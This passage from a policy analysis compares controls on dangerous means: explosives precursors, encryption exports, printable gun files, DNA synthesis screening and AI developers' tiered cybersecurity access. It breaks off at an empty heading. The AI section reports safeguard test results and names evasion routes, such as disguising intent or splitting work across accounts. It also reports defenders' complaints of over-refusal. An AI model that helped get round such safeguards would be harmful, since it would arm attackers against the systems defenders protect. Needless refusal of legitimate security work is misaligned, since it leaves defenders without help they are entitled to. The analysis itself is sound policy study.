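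Eric Ogden replied that nobody expected the order to remove the reasons for the bombing, but that it might deny some bombers the means. David Howell, the minister, accepted that bombers might turn to other substances and said the government would then consider controlling those too.

Powell was probably right about the motive, but means can still matter to a determined attacker. A bombing takes purchases, storage, transport and some skill, and the attacker can fail or attract attention at any of these steps. A long plan allows more time for the attacker to find a substitute and for other people to notice.

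### Metal detectors and hijackings

In 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and there were far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what terrorists did instead. They used quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a method called vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. A simplified equation for kidnappings would be:

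Kidnappings this quarter = a + b × kidnappings last quarter + c × hijackings last quarter + d × M

M is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so d estimates the change that came with them.

Hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings increased. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings with other complex operations about one for one.

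The same number of incidents can cause different amounts of harm, because a hijacker can threaten more than a hundred passengers, while a kidnapper usually holds one person or a few. M also cannot separate the effect of metal detectors from that of an agreement made at about the same time. In February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, many of whom had wanted to reach Cuba.

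A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may lead terrorists to switch to other kinds of attack. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

### Diluted fertilizer in Northern Ireland

The IRA had already switched materials before the 1972 order. Its basic explosive had been gelignite, which quarries and mines use for blasting. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords that stricter controls on gelignite were pushing the bombers towards fertilizer and weedkiller. Howell said that by June these two products made up about two-thirds of the 19,000 lb of explosive material that terrorists had used that year.

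The new rules required a licence to buy ammonium nitrate or any mixture containing more than 79 percent of it. Farmers could still buy fertilizer diluted with chalk or limestone for about £2 a ton more.

The bombers learned to use the diluted product. A minister later told Parliament that fertilizer based on ammonium nitrate had been the bombers' most common ingredient (Hansard, *Terrorist bombs*). British officials nevertheless told the National Research Council in 1997 that dilution had led to fewer bombings, though they described their approach as "only a delaying tactic". The council itself judged that the rules made fertilizer bombs somewhat harder to build but did not prevent them.

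Stronger, undiluted fertilizer was on sale in Great Britain, but the IRA preferred the diluted kind, probably because its many helpers included farmers in Northern Ireland who could conveniently supply it.

The controls on gelignite also had the unwelcome side effect of making bombs larger. Bombs made with commercial explosives had been about the size of a beer keg, but homemade explosive took up more room, so bombers began filling lorries with it. Lorry bombs are harder to hide but can do far more damage. In the 1990s, a few of them caused hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of damage in London and Manchester.

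### A fertilizer ban in Afghanistan

Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in January 2010 and gave farmers 30 days to sell their stocks to the government, according to the military news site StrategyPage (*Afghanistan Bans Explosive Fertilizer*, 2010). The fertilizer remained legal in Pakistan, and smugglers brought it across the border.

GAO's *U.S. Agencies Face Challenges Countering the Use of Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012) cites a Pentagon estimate that insurgents in Afghanistan used about 240 tons of fertilizer to make bombs. That was less than 0.1 percent of what two Pakistani factories could make in a year. Even if 99.9 percent of the factories' output had gone to farmers, the rest would have been enough to make the same number of bombs.

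Sandia National Laboratories' *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives* reports 9,300 bomb incidents in Afghanistan in 2009, the year before the fertilizer ban, and 16,300 homemade bombs in 2012. About 65 percent of the 2012 bombs, or roughly 10,600, were made with ammonium nitrate, which is more than all the incidents in 2009. The two totals may not measure exactly the same thing, and the war had intensified after the United States sent many more troops. Still, the ban clearly did not cut insurgents off from fertilizer.

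Insurgents were also turning to a more expensive industrial chemical, whose share of bombs rose from 13 percent in 2011 to 45 percent in 2013, according to StrategyPage's *Why Potassium Chlorate Matters* (2013). The Washington Times (2013), citing the Pentagon's counter-bomb office, gives the same 45 percent for homemade explosives and 47 percent for fertilizer. Pressure on the fertilizer trade had probably begun to work, but insurgents found a replacement within a few years. These shares do not show whether the replacement made weaker bombs.

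### Knives and vehicles in Europe

Terrorists in the EU now use knives more often than bombs. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* counts 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. They included 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks, five shootings and one vehicle ramming. Six people died, compared with 52 in the London bombings of 2005.

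Attackers who switch to knives usually harm fewer people, but those who switch to vehicles may not. Jihadists completed nine attacks in the EU in 2025, eight with knives and one with a car, killing five people and injuring 81. The car attack, in Munich, caused two of the deaths and 57 of the injuries. In Nice in 2016, a man with a lorry killed 86 people, more than the London bombers did.

Europe's restrictions on explosives precursors may have contributed to the change, but there are other explanations. Europol suggests that attackers choose simple methods because they lack experience or a network to guide them. The Islamic State also urged its supporters to use knives and cars in September 2014, the same month the first EU-wide limits took effect.

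Some plotters still try to make explosives, and Europol says they use precursors sold to the public. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make a bomb to attack a prominent public figure, but were detected through their internet searches.

### When a supplier calls the police

On 1 February 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Texas, according to the Department of Justice. He had ordered a chemical that is common in college laboratories but can also be used to make explosives. The supplier's president told the Los Angeles Times, in *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011), that the company became suspicious a day after shipping the order and had the package sent back.

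A shipping firm also reported the order, and Aldawsari had used his real name, according to CBS News' *Texas bomb plot*. The FBI searched his apartment and found other chemicals, wiring and a journal about his plans. A jury convicted him in 2012, and he received a life sentence. He had already bought other ingredients without anyone stopping him, so the plot could easily have gone undetected.

In 2011, a clerk at a Texas gun shop reported a customer who was buying gunpowder and asking odd questions. The customer, Naser Jason Abdo, was a soldier absent without leave who planned to bomb troops from Fort Hood. Gunpowder is exempt from the federal permit rules, so a permit check would not have caught him. In Britain in 2004, staff at a storage company told police about a large quantity of fertilizer in a rented unit. Police secretly replaced it with a harmless substance and later arrested the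 plotters, some of whom the security services were already watching.

These cases show that reporting can stop an attack, but not how often it does. Working out the rate would require knowing how many plotters bought materials unnoticed, as Nichols did in Kansas and Breivik in Norway. The Los Angeles Times noted that informants or undercover agents had caught the other suspects it compared with Aldawsari.

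False alarms also limit what reporting can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that one purchase in a million is for an attack, and sellers report 90 percent of those and 0.1 percent of innocent purchases. Out of ten million purchases, the police would receive nine reports about attackers and about 10,000 about innocent people. Attackers are so rare that even alert sellers will mostly report harmless customers. Reports are therefore most useful when police can quickly check them against other information, such as what else the suspect has bought.

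### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

Sellers had little reason to turn Aum away. The sect had money, trained chemists and its own companies, which bought chemicals and equipment much as other industrial customers did. Japan did not pass a law specifically against making sarin until the month after the attack. A rule like the EU's for professional users, which requires sellers to check that the buyer has a plausible business, would have been a weak defence. An inspector who asked what the companies made and who bought it would have had a better chance of detecting the plot. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention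 has required governments to monitor some of the main ingredients of nerve agents.

Aum also tried to make biological weapons, but NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes that programme as a failure. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the sect, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). At its launch, he said that a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's failure is therefore weak evidence that controls on biological materials work, because lack of skill could explain it.

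Detection probably did more than purchase controls to limit the harm. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the sect destroyed most of its stock. When its leaders expected a police raid in March, members hurriedly made the small, impure batch used in Tokyo. A purer batch would probably have killed many more people. The police still did not act in time to prevent the attack.

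### Counting rare attacks

Annual totals of terrorist attacks vary widely for reasons that may have nothing to do with access to weapons. The EU recorded 28 attacks in 2022, 120 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 45 in 2025, according to Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm*. More than half of the 2023 attacks were separatist, nearly all of them in Corsica. The totals also depend on which crimes national governments classify as terrorism.

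Mass attacks are much rarer, so chance matters more. If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number of attacks and e is about 2.718. Suppose a country expects five attacks in ten years and passes a law that does nothing. The chance of two attacks or fewer is:

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.007 + 0.034 + 0.084 ≈ 0.12

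So a law with no effect would appear to cut attacks by at least 60 percent about 12 percent of the time. The table also shows that an effective law can appear to fail.

| | Law does nothing | Law halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks in ten years | 5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of two or fewer | 12% | 54% |
| Chance of one or none | 4% | 29% |

Researchers usually want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. When five attacks are expected, that means seeing one or none, and a law that halved the rate of attacks would produce that result only 29 percent of the time. With 20 expected attacks, the chance of detecting the same effect rises to about 79 percent. But at the same rate, collecting that much data would take 40 years, and much else would change in that time.

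These figures understate the uncertainty. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks beforehand, and attacks tend to cluster because attackers copy one another.

### Prices, seizures and case files

Other evidence can show whether a control is making attacks harder, even when there are too few attacks to count.

If a control works, the material it restricts should become more expensive on the black market. Nick Carter, a British general leaving his command in Afghanistan, reported that the price of ammonium nitrate there had risen tenfold, according to the Maclean's article *Taliban's explosives capacity diminished*. His evidence was anecdotal, and higher demand can also raise prices. But the insurgents later switched to a more expensive chemical, which suggests that ammonium nitrate had become harder to get.

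Seizures are harder to interpret. Security forces in Northern Ireland captured 30,623 lb of ammonium nitrate in 1973 and 19,384 lb in 1974, according to Hansard (1975). The drop could mean that the IRA had less of it or that searches were less successful. Seizures of bomb materials in Afghanistan rose from 30 tons in 2009 to 444 tons in 2012, according to The Express Tribune, while the number of bombs was also rising. Seizure figures are more informative when investigators can estimate how much they missed.

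Forensic records can show whether bombs have become weaker or fail more often. Casualty figures are a poor substitute because they also depend on defences. For example, American casualties from bombs in Afghanistan fell in 2012, but The Daily Herald's *Fertilizer smuggled into Afghanistan for bombs* attributed the fall to troops getting better at finding the bombs.

Case files can show the step at which a plot failed. Europol describes two men who planned to shoot police officers and others in Stockholm. They travelled to Czechia in September 2023 for guns and ammunition but could not get any, and they never carried out the attack. This is fairly direct evidence that access mattered, although Europol does not explain why they could not get them. Case files overrepresent careless plotters, because police learn less about the ones they do not catch.

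Governments could collect more of this evidence if they started before a control took effect. In 2012 GAO found that the State Department lacked the measures to judge whether American aid was helping Pakistan counter homemade bombs. Even a simple record of black-market prices and bomb failures before and after Afghanistan's ban would have given better evidence of its effects.

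## What happened when controlled objects could be sent as files?

Aldawsari's supplier had its parcel sent back, but nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. Since the 1990s governments have faced this problem with encryption software, gun designs and the genetic sequences of dangerous microbes. They largely gave up trying to keep strong encryption from the public. They have kept more control over guns and microbes, because someone with the file still needs physical things to hurt anyone.

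### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, it was used mainly by governments and armies. In the early 1990s, the United States still classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence, according to a statement quoted in the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

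The controls were tiered by key length. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

40-bit keys: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

128-bit keys: 2¹²⁸ ≈ 340 trillion trillion trillion

In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Trying every 128-bit key on the same machines would have taken more than 10²³ years.

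The limit on exported encryption resembled the EU's concentration limits for explosives precursors, but it left a much less useful product. Hydrogen peroxide at 12 percent still disinfects, while a student with access to a computer laboratory could break the 40-bit encryption on a bank transfer. Software also continued to support the weak version after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which exposed Americans as much as anyone else.

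Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Friends posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP, so a conviction would not have removed their copies.

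The rules also let anyone export a printed book containing encryption source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read), but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk, as the Ninth Circuit explained. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into working software. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it never stopped these books.

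Large software companies obeyed the controls, so for several years most people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption. But a criminal who cared about secrecy could download PGP, so the controls mostly weakened the protection of ordinary people who used the software that came with their computer.

### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input into a short fingerprint. He designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of its instructions and an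 academic paper about it. The department dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

Bernstein argued that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get permission before they publish.

The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without telling the user anything. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument two to one. The majority pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. It also held that speech does not lose its protection just because a machine can use it.

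The ruling was narrow. The judges objected to a particular licensing system, in which officials could refuse permission on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. An application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. A system with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt court review might have survived. The judges took no position on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that they did not treat all software as expression. Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library, a site that summarises internet cases.

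FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that the decision might not last. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. Before the new hearing, the government loosened the rules. From January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption after a single review, and programmers could post public source code online if they told the government where it was. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules until 2003, when a judge dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of prosecution.

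Two later rulings carry more legal weight. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by a law professor, Peter Junger. In 2001 a third upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs. That court agreed that the program was speech but held that Congress could restrict what it did, as long as the law did not target the ideas in it. American courts therefore treat at least some code as speech but may still allow restrictions on it.

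Courts also allow prior restraint if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. The government did not claim that Snuffle met this test. It had tried a similar argument in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. Building a hydrogen bomb still required materials and factories that no reader had.

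Governments still try to read criminals' messages, but they now focus more on the devices and companies that handle them than on the encryption itself. In 2020, for example, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and made thousands of arrests. Such operations help police investigate particular networks, but they do not let police decide who may have strong encryption.

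### A pistol on the internet

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, single-shot pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered Wilson to take them down under the export rules that Bernstein had challenged. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

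Wilson's group sued in 2015, making a free-speech argument like Bernstein's. A printable gun file is both a drawing for people to study and a set of instructions for a machine, so it falls partly on each side of the distinction the government had drawn in Bernstein's case. In 2016, an appeals court declined to let the group publish while the case continued. It reasoned that a delay would harm the group only temporarily, but if the group published the files and then lost, they would stay online permanently. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

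In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let Wilson publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement before most of its terms could take effect. Wilson then offered to mail the files to American customers, which export rules did not prohibit. The Commerce Department took over the controls in 2021, and its rules require a licence to post a file online if a printer or machine tool can use it directly to make a gun. Some states restrict the files further. New Jersey, for example, made it a crime in 2018 to give them to people there who are not licensed gun manufacturers.

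These rules have made the files harder to find on ordinary websites but have not removed them. Designs have improved, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with partly printed guns, but printed guns can still be unreliable in inexperienced hands. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some with printed parts. The guns jammed repeatedly. He could not get into the synagogue, but he killed two people nearby.

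In the United States, buying a kit of nearly finished parts has been an easier way to get an untraceable gun than printing one. Companies sold these kits without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable homemade guns to federal investigators in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, though better reporting may explain some of the increase.

In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule that treated kits as guns if a buyer could readily turn them into working weapons. Sellers of these kits need a federal licence and must check buyers, record sales and add serial numbers, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that Justice Gorsuch,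 writing for the majority, found that the 1968 gun law covered at least some kits. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that sellers can still argue that the rule does not apply to a particular product. A kit that needs special tools or expertise may not be covered.

The case was about the meaning of the gun law and did not involve free speech. The rule covers boxes of parts that companies sell and deliver, so ATF can enforce it much as it enforces the rules on ordinary gun sales, but the rule gives ATF no power over the files.

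### Europe's plan to criminalise blueprints

The European Union is trying to control the files themselves. In February, the European Commission proposed a directive that would make it a crime across the EU to create, acquire, possess or share blueprints for printing illicit guns (*Commission proposes new rules to combat the trafficking of illicit firearms*, 2026). It would apply only to intentional acts and not change the rules for legal gun owners.

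On 4 December national governments agreed on their position in the Council of the EU. They want much lower penalties than the Commission proposed for most gun offences, but the same penalty for blueprints. The table gives the figures from the Commission and Infobae's *Los 27 quieren que la compra y difusión de planos* (2026). Each figure is the lowest maximum sentence a country could set, so judges could still give shorter sentences.

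| Offence | Commission, February 2026 | Council, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or trafficking illicit guns | 8 years | 3 years |
| Possessing an illicit gun | 5 years | 1 or 2 years, depending on the type |
| Falsifying a gun's markings | 4 years | 1 year |
| Blueprint offences | 2 years | 2 years |

Governments also removed an article that would have made companies liable for failures of supervision. Infobae reported that Spain thought the removal would weaken the directive, and that Germany and others agreed. ABC Color's *Consejo UE acuerda posición negociadora sobre nuevas normas contra el tráfico* (2026) reported that the ministers planned a first round of talks with the European Parliament for 17 December, but that Parliament still had to settle its own position.

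The directive is unlikely to get the files off the internet, because many of the people who host them live outside the EU. It would probably be most useful for letting police arrest someone who has the files and a printer but has not finished a gun. Britain's 1883 law on possessing explosives helped police in a similar way and raised a similar worry about innocent people. A journalist or a museum curator may have a good reason to keep a gun file, so whether they are breaking the law will depend on how countries define "illicit" possession.

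### Ordering DNA

Scientists publish the genetic sequences of dangerous microbes as text, with one letter for each of the four chemical building blocks of DNA. The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s, although only two approved laboratories may hold the virus. Governments have mostly accepted publication because sequences are useful. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers elsewhere started work within days, without waiting for a sample.

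To turn a sequence into DNA, a laboratory usually sends it as a text file to a synthesis company, which builds the molecule. In 2002 American scientists reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. This took a skilled team, but it showed that restricting samples of a virus is not enough to control access to it.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how DNA companies like his screen orders. Software first compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA. A match may be innocent, since harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers need parts of real pathogens. Researchers testing screening systems have found that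 some orders that should be stopped can get through.

The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the government told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from companies that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

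The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check all orders above a set length with approved software, and keep records for at least eight years. The software's operators must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. If a researcher breaks the rules, the whole institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

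The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. This keeps some control over the machine after it is sold.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may screen them anyway, but a supplier with only private customers can save money by not screening. Gammack wants a law because a company that skips the checks may win the order. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists and former officials called for mandatory screening. The signatories included the heads of several AI companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

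Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in January 2026 (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its new term begins in January 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the new policy real progress but doubted that the agency responsible for testing the software would get enough funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

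The UK has relied on guidance from October 2024 that recommends that companies screen but doesn't require it, and it is unclear when ministers might make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and national governments must approve before it becomes law.

Differences between countries' rules matter because DNA is easy to ship. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's synthesis providers are in China, so strict American rules could send some customers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign companies will adopt screening so that they can keep selling to American laboratories.

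### What a person with the file still needs

| | Encryption | Guns | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments regulated | Exports of strong encryption | Gun sales, then online gun files | Samples of dangerous microbes |
| What got out | Working software and its source code | Printable designs | Published genomes |
| What someone with the file still needs | An ordinary computer | A printer, other parts, ammunition and some skill | Synthetic DNA, a laboratory and a lot of skill |
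| Where control moved | Devices and communication companies | Kits, and in the EU's plan, possession of files | Synthesis companies and their machines |

Control was weakest for encryption because the file was already the finished tool and almost everyone who wanted it had a computer. It has been strongest for DNA because few people can make a long piece of DNA themselves, so most have to order it from a company.

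Guns are in between, and how much a gun file helps depends on the country. Many Europeans can buy a 3D printer but cannot legally buy ammunition without a licence, so the file alone is of limited use to them. In much of the United States, ammunition is easy to buy, but so are guns, so the file adds less to what people can already do. It matters most there to people who would fail a background check.

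Three cases are too few to prove that the missing physical ingredient explains the difference. Encryption also had powerful supporters, because online shopping and banking depend on it, while few companies have much to gain from gun files. No known terrorist attempt to order a pathogen has tested DNA screening, so its record may be due more to the difficulty of the laboratory work than to the checks.

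DNA synthesis may not stay scarce either, because as benchtop machines improve, more laboratories will be able to make DNA without ordering it from a company. Building screening into the machines is reasonable while only a few firms make them, although the new American rule does not cover machines that laboratories already own. Screening would be harder to build into 3D printers, because millions of people have them at home and gun parts are hard to distinguish automatically from ordinary parts such as brackets.

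## How do AI developers grade access today?

The operator of a hosted AI model can refuse a request because it owns the machines, just as a DNA synthesis company can refuse an order. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began using this control to give some customers more access than others. Their most developed programmes are in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

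The public gets models that refuse a range of security requests. People who prove they work in security get fewer refusals, and a small group of organisations gets the fewest.

| Who | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Ordinary safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Verified defenders, including individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
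| The smallest group | Specialized Access | Daybreak Red, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's tiers differ mostly in their software settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2, which is available to the public, and Mythos 5.2, which is available to vetted customers, are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic can therefore move a customer between tiers without replacing the model, whereas a dynamite dealer would have to replace the product. OpenAI changes settings too, but it also trains separate cyber models for its higher tiers.

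### Applying to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that got access first, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Professionals who used Anthropic's weaker models could apply to a separate programme with a single tier. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

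Anyone can still ask Claude to review code or fix known flaws. People whose work goes beyond this, such as malware analysts, can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the requirements. A volunteer who maintains open-source software, for example, needs a paid account, a passport or similar document, a description of the work and possibly a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration number and declare that it uses basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

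Red Team Access also allows users to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and attack systems with permission. Only organisations can apply. An established testing firm must show one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Applicants also declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. At most 75 people in an organisation may use this tier.

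Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and is limited to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

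Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that Red Team users still run into blocks if, for instance, they try to deploy ransomware.

Anthropic can check an applicant's passport or accreditation, but it relies partly on applicants' word that they will test only systems they have permission to attack. It can also monitor what customers do once they have access. Customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, so that automated systems can flag possible misuse and staff can review the flags.

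Since October, Anthropic has added Mythos 5.2 to the programme and begun accepting applications from companies that want to build Claude into defensive products for their own customers, as long as those customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It has also opened a Life Sciences Verification Program. Earlier in the year, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, and that it was working with the US government on access for researchers.

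### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added higher tiers, and the highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. OpenAI responded with a newer cyber model and two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

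An individual can apply for Blue but normally not for Red. OpenAI requires applicants to be adults with a paid plan, to verify their identity and to sign in with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October to meet these requirements.

The checks may have been lighter before. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup, looks for security flaws as a hobby. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, he told Fernholz that he joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine some widely used code, and in two hours it found a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running the Ubuntu operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it.

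Justicz's discovery is a good argument for giving amateurs access. It is also worrying, because a criminal with a clean driving licence could have made the same search and told nobody. A security key makes it harder for a thief to take over a defender's account, but it doesn't show what the account's owner intends.

When an organisation applies for access, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended work and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers must turn on the reduced refusals, which are off by default, and may not pass the access on to their own customers.

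OpenAI grades access to a single model, its flagship Astra. Ordinary users can get Astra with standard safeguards, while approved Red customers can get it with fewer refusals. In late November OpenAI extended the option of fewer refusals to Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red.

On 5 November OpenAI added another step. *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Red customers need separate approval to use it, and their API connections must come from approved network addresses.

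OpenAI handles biology separately. It first offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, to approved enterprise customers in the United States.

### Fifty trials at each level

Anthropic tested its own tiers with Claude Opus 5.5. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards. The challenges require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages.

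| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without approval, every trial ended at the first prompt. With Red Team Access, the model completed 68 percent of trials, and the other 16 failed without any block. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6 percent with no safeguards, so the Red Team safeguards made practically no difference on these tasks. Any protection at that level has to come from choosing customers carefully and monitoring what they do.

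Blocking 50 trials out of 50 is impressive, but the sample is small. If each attempt had a chance p of getting past the safeguards, the probability of seeing none succeed in 50 independent attempts would be:

(1 − p)⁵⁰

If the safeguards miss each attempt independently with probability p, the chance that they stop all 50 attempts is (1 − p)^50. This stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 0.058, so the result is compatible with safeguards that miss one attempt in 17. The attempts were probably not independent, since there were only ten challenges, with five attempts at each. If all five attempts at a challenge always had the same outcome, the exponent would be 10, and p could be as high as 0.26.

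The four successes under Defense Access also matter, because individuals can get that tier. At an 8 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would give someone a 57 percent chance of at least one success. But they would probably trigger several blocks, and staff might notice.

These results don't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who disguised the purpose of the work or split it into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. They also don't show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, which is defenders' main complaint. And because the tests started with the tier already assigned, they couldn't show whether Anthropic would have approved a criminal. GAO's undercover purchases to test radioactive-materials licensing would be a better model for testing approval. An outside team could apply with false credentials and see how far it got.

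### How a capability reaches the top tier

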